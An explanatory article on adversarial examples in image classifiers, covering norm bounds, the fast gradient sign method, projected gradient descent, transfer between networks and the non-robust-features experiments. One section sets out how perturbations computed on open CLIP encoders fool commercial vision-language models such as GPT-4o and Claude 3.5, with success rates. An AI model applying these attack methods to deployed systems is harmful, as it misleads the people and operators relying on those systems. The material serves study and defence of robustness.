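# Adversarial examples in deep neural networks, from invisible perturbations to natural images and unusual viewpoints

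## What an adversarial example is, and the kinds of change that fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that a neural network mislabels but a person would still label correctly. In the standard case, somebody changes the pixel values of a photograph so slightly that it looks the same, but a network that recognised the original now gives a different answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name in a paper on deep networks first circulated in 2013. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the practice of fooling classifiers back to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the e-mails. Most work since Szegedy's paper concerns images, partly because anyone can check the result by looking at it.

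### From pixels to probabilities

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. An image classifier takes these numbers as input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list.

Two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are used throughout the research. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes, usually split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, so a classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores (lecture slides from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, 2025). ImageNet holds larger photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take these photographs as inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as in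 a CIFAR-10 image.

The layers of the network turn the input into scores. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Training adjusts the weights in these sums, often millions of them. A last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. For example, if a network with three classes gives an image the scores 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the network's answer is "cat".

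Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the image above shows a cat, the loss is −ln(0.84), or about 0.17. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln(0.11), or about 2.2.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. During training, a program computes the gradient with respect to the weights, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of labelled images.

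The gradient calculation used to train a network can also be applied to an image's pixels. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 numbers that make up one image. The gradient shows which way to change each number to increase the loss. Most attacks on image classifiers start from this calculation and change the image so that the trained network misclassifies it.

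### The network errs, and people do not

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the definition with two functions. One, f(x), is the label that the network gives to an image x. The other, O(x), is the label that people would give it, with a special value for images that people could not label at all. At its broadest, an adversarial example is an image x′ for which the two disagree. For an altered copy of a cat photograph this comes to two conditions:

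- The network errs: f(x′) is something other than "cat".
- People keep the original label: O(x′) is still "cat".

Without the condition about people, the task would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the cat photograph with one of a dog and the network would correctly answer "dog". This condition is also hard to check. A computer can evaluate f in a fraction of a second, but O has no formula, and the only sure way to find its value is to ask people.

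Researchers disagree about whether the definition should also require an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that the literature has no consistent definition and adopts one in which somebody must have designed the input to cause a mistake. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) also requires that an adversary created the input, because this separates adversarial examples from the mistakes that every classifier makes without an adversary. That distinction is useful, but the requirement excludes unaltered photographs that fool one classifier after another, which *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) calls natural adversarial examples. A definition that doesn't require an attacker includes these photographs but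 blurs the line between adversarial examples and ordinary errors. In practice, researchers reserve the word "adversarial" for errors that somebody looked for, whether by computing an alteration or by searching through photographs.

### Norms, epsilon and what they leave out

Since nobody can compute O, most research replaces the condition about people with a limit on size. The perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes that turn x into x′, with one entry for each number in the image. A norm boils this list down to a single size, and the norm bound, written ε (epsilon), is the largest size that the attacker may use. Two norms matter most:

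- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|). A bound on it lets the attacker alter every number in the image, but none by more than ε.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). A bound on it limits the total, so the attacker can make a few large changes or a great many tiny ones.

A third, the L0 "norm", counts how many entries have changed and ignores by how much.

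The most common bound for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity ε of 8/255. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or 3.1% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended networks, uses this bound for CIFAR-10 and half of it, 4/255, for ImageNet. Its L2 bound for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of that to change one value by half its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values in the image and change each by less than 1% of the range.

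Once the size of the change is bounded, a program can test whether x′ is an adversarial example by checking that f(x′) differs from the correct label and that the size of x′ − x is at most ε. The test assumes that people would give every image within ε of the original the same label. This is safe when ε is small enough, but not in general. With a larger ε, people may label an image within the bound differently, and they may still give the original label to an image outside it.

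A bound can let in too much. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch next to a version in which a pineapple has taken the bird's place, at an L2 distance of 19. Beside these they put a third version, the goldfinch photograph with random noise of exactly the same L2 size. The norm cannot tell the two changes apart. (Attackers can exploit this gap by altering what an image really shows while the network's answer stays put, which is a different kind of failure.)

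A bound can also exclude changes that people barely notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel value, so the distance is large even though hardly anyone will see a difference. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) uses this example to argue against norms of this family. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in such a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

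A better measure of the distance between images would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is out of reach in practice, because building it is as hard as solving the recognition task itself. On a perfect measure, any two images with the same human label would be closer together than any two with different labels, so copying the label of the nearest known image would classify every new image without error. Approximations do exist. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) measures distance by comparing the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. This distance correlates well with human judgements of similarity, but it means that the limits on an attack against one network depend on another.

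Pixel norms are popular partly out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. The choice of ε also varies: *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), which studies ballot images, treats changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit, as imperceptible.

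Basart gives two good reasons for the standard bound of 8/255: larger perturbations could change the label a human annotator would give, and a shared limit makes methods comparable. A perturbation within this bound may still be visible to someone who compares the two images closely, even if it doesn't change the label. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, since failure within the bound is a real defect, but a network that resists these changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

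### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is meant to be the share it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the bound. For a single CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, so a complete check would have to cover up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case) even for single-layer networks.

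Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking a network and counting the images it still classifies correctly. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%. If an attack finds a working perturbation for 300 of the 900, robust accuracy is 60%. If a better attack on the same network fools it on 50 more, the figure drops to 55%. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, because it counts the images still classified correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried. A weak attack, or a good one with badly chosen settings, makes a network look more robust than it is. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the allowed limit can succeed on a given image, but this bound is often far below the true value.

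### What the attacker aims for and has access to

An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the network labels it as anything other than a cat. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand, say "dog", and succeeds only if the network gives that label. An untargeted attack changes the pixels to raise the loss for "cat", while a targeted one changes them to lower the loss for "dog". Untargeted attacks are easier because more outcomes count as success. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) mention in *Adversarial Examples* that one way to carry out an untargeted attack is to run several targeted ones and keep the smallest perturbation.

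Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that this attacker has no gradient to follow and that every query takes time and money. The attack is easier when the system returns the full list of probabilities, which shows whether the last small change helped, than when it returns only the top label. Some attackers avoid most of the queries by computing a perturbation on their own network and trying it on the target. A perturbation is said to transfer when it fools a network other than the one used to compute it.

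Researchers usually test defences with white-box access because, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. In the standard scenario, the attacker has the model and writes altered pixel values directly into its input, which Basart calls largely unrealistic as a security threat.

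### Four kinds of change

Many real attackers don't need to hide their changes. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and viewers will notice but won't mind as long as they can follow the fight. The definition of an adversarial example depends on whether people still recognise the content, not on whether they notice the change. The table sorts four kinds of change with this distinction in mind.

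| Kind of change | What changes | Does a person notice? | Is an attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel perturbation | The pixel values of a finished image, within a norm bound | Usually not | Yes, to compute the perturbation |
| Altered physical object | The surface of a real object, such as a sign with stickers on it | Often, but the object stays recognisable | Yes, to design and apply the alteration |
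| Unmodified photograph | Nothing | There is no change to notice | No, though somebody has to find the photograph |
| New viewpoint on an unaltered object | The position of the camera or the pose of the object | Yes, the angle can look odd, but people can usually still name the object | No, though a search can find the worst angles |

The norm bound works well only for small pixel perturbations. An altered road sign has to fool the network from many distances and in changing light, so the attacker no longer controls the exact pixel values the network receives. An unmodified photograph has no original to measure a distance from. Moving a camera around an object reveals some surfaces and hides others, which is a bigger change than rotating a flat picture. Two photographs of the same chair from different sides can differ as much in pixel values as photographs of two different things. In these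 cases, researchers can't use a norm bound to ensure that people still recognize the object, so they have to use other methods, such as choosing objects and photographs that people can plainly identify.

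## The panda classified as a gibbon after an invisible change

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. An image classifier labelled it correctly, but after researchers at Google changed its pixel values by an amount too small to see, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with near certainty. They found the change with a single gradient calculation, whereas the first perturbations of this kind, a year earlier, required a much slower search.

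### The search for the smallest change

Much work on image recognition assumed that a network that labels an image correctly will also label its close neighbours correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by looking for the nearest neighbour that breaks the rule. They took an image x, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and picked a wrong label l. Then they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm that met two conditions:

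- The network labels x + r as l.
- Every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a substitute:

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The term c·|r| grows with the size of the perturbation. The loss term is calculated with l as the correct label, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in l. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers minimised their sum with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine, and tried different values of c to find a small perturbation that still produced the label l. The result is approximate, so a smaller perturbation may exist.

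The researchers tried this on AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, and altered a variety of photographs so that it labelled every one an ostrich. Across 64 images, the typical (root-mean-square) change was 0.0065 per pixel value, or less than 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They chose the images at random, and the search found a perturbation for every image they tried on every network. One of these networks had about a billion parameters and had learned from some 10 million images taken from YouTube. Perturbed images stopped a car detector built on top of it from recognising cars.

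This was puzzling, because the same networks did well on test images they had never seen. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. A test set would then almost never contain one, but a deliberate search would find one nearby.

They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can magnify the difference between two inputs. The limits range from a factor of 2.75 to a factor of 11, and their product is about 790,000, so a tiny difference between two images could in principle become enormous by the last layer. A low product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but because it is only an upper limit, a high one doesn't prove that they exist.

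### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a formula. Write J for the loss, and g₁, …, gₙ for its gradient with respect to the n numbers in the image. For a small perturbation η, the loss changes almost in proportion to the slopes:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible, and the L-infinity bound allows each ηᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. No pixel value's allowance depends on what happens to the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The perturbed image is therefore

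x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. The loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method. It ignores how steep each slope is, because the bound allows the same change to every pixel value, and even a gentle slope adds something. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, the method aims at speed rather than a high success rate.

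GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered photograph, made with ε = 0.007, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The attack only pushed the image away from "panda", without targeting any other label. The pattern of signs on its own looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

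An ε of 0.007 is about the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's input rescaling. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that he had altered the 32-bit numbers fed into the network, and that the change was too small to affect the 8-bit image printed in the paper. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would therefore have removed the change.

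With larger perturbations, the method worked on most images. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. A simple classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deeper model that was among the best of its day, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

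### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had previously attributed the problem to the networks' extreme non-linearity.

In a model that computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, a perturbation η changes the sum by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. If every change has size ε and the same sign as its weight, every term is positive, and the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The perturbation's effect on the sum therefore grows with n, while its L-infinity norm stays at ε.

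An image at the usual ImageNet size has 150,528 input values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and an attacker changes each input by 0.007, each change shifts the output by only 0.00007 on average. When every change has the same sign as its weight, these shifts add up to 0.00007 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, the shifts mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical total is then 0.00007 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.03.

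If this sum is the score for one class, then after softmax a rise of 10.5 multiplies the odds of that class against any other by about 36,000, while a rise of 0.03 multiplies them by 1.03. The noise would look equally faint in both altered photographs.

These figures are only an illustration, because no image classifier in common use is a single weighted sum over the whole image. In AlexNet, for example, each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three color channels, or 363 numbers, and its output passes through seven more layers. Networks with more inputs also tend to have smaller weights. But if the weights are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, the aligned shift still grows as images get larger.

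Goodfellow and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence that deep networks behave in a similar way. They moved an image steadily along the direction of the gradient signs and plotted the network's ten scores. The lines were close to straight over long stretches, and once the wrong class had taken the lead it kept it over a wide range of ε. That fits badly with the idea of rare pockets scattered among correct answers. They also tested some rival explanations:

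- If each network merely had its own quirks, averaging several should cancel them out. An average of twelve networks still got 91.1% of the altered digits wrong.
- If the trouble came from learning only to tell classes apart, a model that also learned what digits look like should resist. The one they tried got 97.5% wrong.

The researchers found that one type of model, the radial basis function network, reacted differently. It gives a high output only near certain learned points. A shallow one misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions to fit even the training data well. They concluded that the same property makes networks easy to train and easy to fool.

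### Where the linear picture breaks down

Most modern image networks are linear in pieces, because many of their units output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The network computes a single linear formula as long as no unit crosses its threshold, and each crossing changes the formula. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to find every such crossing on the straight line between two images. Taken literally, the linear explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version share one formula. The study found that they don't, and that the formula changes more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

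That is a fair objection to the strict version of the claim. A looser version still holds, because a network can change its formula many times along a line while the loss keeps rising overall. Attack results also support the looser version. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran two attacks on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with the same bound of 16/255. The one-step method succeeded on 49.2% of images, and a version with ten smaller steps succeeded on 99.6%. If the network were exactly linear within the bound, one step would already give the best possible perturbation. So the gradient at the original image is a useful guide, but it becomes less accurate as the image changes.

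### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient along the way. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, credits the method to Madry and colleagues (2017) and gives it in a form that comes down to these steps:

1. Start from the original image x and add random noise between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
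3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back inside the bound. Any value more than ε away from its original moves back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In formula form, one round is x′ₜ₊₁ = Π(x′ₜ + α · sign(∇J(x′ₜ))), where Π stands for the projection.

When ε is 8, the earlier red value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. With α set to 2, a random start at 123 and a positive slope for the first three rounds, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the slope then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value drops to 126. A one-step attack would have moved the value from 120 straight to 128 and left it there.

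The projection also has to keep pixel values in the valid range, so a value that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, even though ε would allow 258. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which calls projected gradient descent one of the strongest attacks of its kind, includes this requirement in the projection step. Under an L2 bound, the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε by scaling all its values by the same factor.

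Because the start is random, a second run can take a different route and succeed where the first one failed. Ten rounds take longer than one because each needs its own gradient calculation. Researchers also use the method during training to make networks more resistant to adversarial examples.

### Why random noise rarely works

Random noise, such as the noise from a camera, is much less likely to fool a network than a small perturbation designed to do so. Szegedy and colleagues checked this on MNIST. Designed perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 reduced it only to 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

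The reason is geometric. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. If a flat boundary separates the region the network labels "cat" from the region it labels "aeroplane", the shortest path across is perpendicular to that boundary. In a space with a large number of dimensions, n, a random direction is almost perpendicular to this path, so a random change of length δ typically moves the point only about δ/√n towards or away from the boundary. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, that is less than 2% of the length of the change.

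Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn this into a theorem. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius δ, the chance that one sample crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

This comes to about 1 in 10 million in 3,072 dimensions with noise up to ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. With noise only up to twice as long, it is smaller than 1 in 10¹⁹².

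They also measured the effect on real networks. They trained separate networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and found a small adversarial perturbation for about 90% of test images. For each of these images they then drew 2,000 random perturbations and checked whether any of them changed the label. The figures are medians over the pairs of classes:

| Largest random perturbation, compared with the adversarial one | Images that at least one of 2,000 random perturbations fooled |
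|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 0.17% |
| 5 times as long | 2.57% |
| 10 times as long | 40.57% |

On ImageNet, where images have many more dimensions, ten times the length was enough for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images with ResNet-50 and 1.4% with VGG19, another standard classifier.

These results support the theorem's main point, but the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool with noise than the formula allows. At ten times the length, 2,000 draws should succeed on at most about 1 image in 5,000, but they succeeded on two in five. Either the real boundaries curve towards the image in places, or the attack overestimated the distance to them. An overestimate is quite possible, because the attack searched along only one direction for each image. If the true distance was half the measured one, the flat-boundary formula would allow the high rate.

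Random noise is therefore a poor test of whether a network is vulnerable, and it is also a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and another with noise spread evenly between those limits. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits, respectively, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Sutton and colleagues found that even training with large random perturbations did little to reduce vulnerability on CIFAR-10, and it made the network much less accurate on ordinary images.

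### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify many images when added to them. An attacker who has one can add it to new images without further calculation.

The linear explanation makes such patterns likely. In a purely linear model, the best direction for a perturbation depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image the attacker wants to push across a given boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a perturbation's direction matters more than its starting point, and that this is why perturbations carry over from one clean image to another.

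Sutton and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the balls overlap, and a flat boundary runs halfway between their centres. Take two random images from the same class, and consider every perturbation that pushes one of them past the boundary by more than a margin γ. For points spread evenly through the balls, the probability that all of these perturbations also work on the other image is at least

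(1 − (1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))²

With a margin of 0.1, this guarantees a probability of 39% in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit and 96% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In high dimensions, almost all the points in a ball lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary, so a push that moves one across it will move nearly all of them across. The theorem concerns two idealised classes, and photographs of cats don't fill a ball evenly, so only experiments can measure the proportion of real images that one pattern causes a network to misclassify.

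### From one network to another

Perturbations also carry over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks, two on one half and one on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits. The researchers then computed the smallest perturbations that would fool one of the networks on every test digit, and showed the altered digits to the other two:

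- A network of a different size, trained on the same half, got 26.2% wrong.
- A network of the same size, trained on the other half, got 5.9% wrong.
- Random noise of about the same strength produced error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%.

The smallest perturbations transferred only weakly to a network that shared no training images with the original. When the researchers enlarged them from a typical size of 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. A minimal perturbation moves an image just past the first network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away.

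According to the linear explanation, a perturbation works if it points broadly in the direction of the gradient and is large enough. Adversarial images therefore fill wide regions, and the regions of two similar networks overlap, so an image that fools one can also fool the other. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why they often make the *same* mistake. They computed adversarial digits on a maxout network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. With a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that their proposal doesn't account for all transfer, and a later explanation attributes transfer to predictive patterns in the data that different networks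 all learn.

Transfer between large modern networks is less dependable. Wang and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs on ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks. Like ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. The table gives the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

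| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Ten steps with momentum and averaged gradients | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |

The plain ten-step attack almost always fools ResNet-50 but does worse than the one-step attack on the other networks, probably because its extra steps exploit details specific to ResNet-50. Adding momentum, which makes each step partly follow the direction of earlier ones, removes this disadvantage. Averaging the gradient over many slightly different versions of the image helps further, presumably because a direction that works for all of them depends less on one network's details.

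These attacks are still hard to transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer, although GRA, another method in the same benchmark, reached 46.3% on ViT. The bound also affects comparisons with other rates, because Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit in tests of ImageNet defences. For targeted attacks, the benchmark allows 300 steps instead of ten.

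### Changing what commercial models say an image shows

Vision-language models such as GPT-4o answer questions about images in ordinary sentences. The companies that run them don't publish the weights, so attackers compute perturbations on CLIP, an openly available model that relates images to text. CLIP contains an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, so two images with similar content usually have similar embeddings too.

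An attacker can use this to make the encoder represent a picture of one thing as if it showed another. The attacker picks a target image, say of a dog, and computes its embedding. The attacker then alters the pixels of the original picture in small gradient steps, within a norm bound, to bring its embedding closer to the target's, submits the altered picture to the commercial model, and asks what it shows. If the commercial model's encoder responds similarly, the answer will describe a dog.

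*SGHA-Attack* (2026) uses three CLIP image encoders at once and tests the results on GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. It reports a fooling rate, the share of answers that misdescribe the image, and a targeted success rate, the share that match the attacker's target. On Claude 3.5, which the paper treats as a robust model, its method had a fooling rate of 67% and a targeted success rate of 26%. M-Attack, an earlier method with the same three-encoder set-up, had rates of 52% and 7%.

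*SGHA-Attack* also uses CLIP models to score how close the answers are in meaning to the target. On GPT-4o, its method scored 0.61 and M-Attack scored 0.57, a much smaller gap than the one in targeted success on Claude 3.5. An answer can raise the similarity score by being close to the target without matching it, so the score can't replace a success rate.

All three companies had released newer models by 2026. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested one of them, GPT-5.4, alongside GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It found that perturbations transfer less well to commercial models in the default set-up, and attributed this to the larger gap between the open encoder and the model under attack. When it computed the perturbations on several encoders together and varied the input image during the calculation, its method outperformed earlier ones on all three models. In tests on a wide range of open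 vision-language models, some techniques that improve transfer between vision transformers brought only limited gains.

Some evidence suggests that newer models resist attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) computed attacks on ALBEF, an older open model that relates images to text, and tested them on small commercial models from OpenAI. SGA, an established attack, succeeded 69.0% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and 68.6% on GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 32.9% on GPT-5 Nano and 47.4% on GPT-5 Mini. These rates are not comparable with those for Claude 3.5. The attack alters the caption as well as the image, and in the paper's tests on open models, the models only had to say whether the two matched. If an altered caption no longer fits the picture, "no" may be the right answer, so such a rate can overstate how often the model misreads the image.

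Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted attacks on small open models, using pairs of unrelated images as originals and targets. The success rate passed 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger perturbation sizes, but stayed around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every size tested. The study suggests investigating Phi-3.5-Vision's architecture to find out why.

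## Training on wrong labels to find out what perturbations contain

Adversarial perturbations look like static to people, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them contain patterns that help predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Until then, researchers had mostly treated perturbations as the product of some flaw, such as overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues tested their proposal by training networks on images whose labels all looked wrong.

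### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, written y = +1 (say, cats) and y = −1 (dogs), their definitions come down to this:

- A useful feature has a positive average value of y · f(x), so high values tend to go with cats and low values with dogs.
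- A robust feature keeps a positive average even after an attacker has changed every image, within the norm bound, to make y · f(x) as low as possible.
- A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on unaltered images, but an attacker can push the average below zero.

Suppose ear shape has an average of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. The remaining 0.7 still points to the right class, so ear shape is robust. If a faint texture has an average of 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2 and points to the wrong class.

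A network can come to depend on such a texture simply because the texture is accurate. The paper analyses this for two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points (Gaussian distributions). For example, one measurement might average +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so that alone it is right about 84% of the time. A second might average only +0.1 and −0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that it is almost never wrong. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. A typical cat scores 1 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 26. An attacker who lowers the second measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to −24, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. In the paper's analysis, adversarial training has the same effect as adding uncertainty to the second measurement, which reduces its weight.

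### Training on images with the wrong labels

The main experiment looks for features of this kind in real images:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image. In one version this is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets "deer" and every dog gets "frog". In the other version it is a random class.
3. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, that makes the network give the image that class.
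4. Store the altered image with the new label and discard the old one.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The researchers repeated this on a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the reduced ImageNet.

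| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version gives stronger evidence about what perturbations contain. Every training image perturbed from a cat is labeled "deer", so the new network could learn that cat shapes mean "deer", that whatever the perturbation contains means "deer", or both. A network that learned only from the shapes would call ordinary cats deer and get nearly every test image wrong. Perturbations that contained only quirks of the first network wouldn't help, because ordinary photographs of deer don't contain those quirks. But the new network got 43.7% of the test images right, so the perturbations must contain something that also occurs in real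 photographs of deer. The first network must use it too, since adding it changed that network's answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the new network against the shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat. It scored only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible animals. As a control, they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which small perturbations rarely fool. A network trained on the resulting images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible animals, as a person would.

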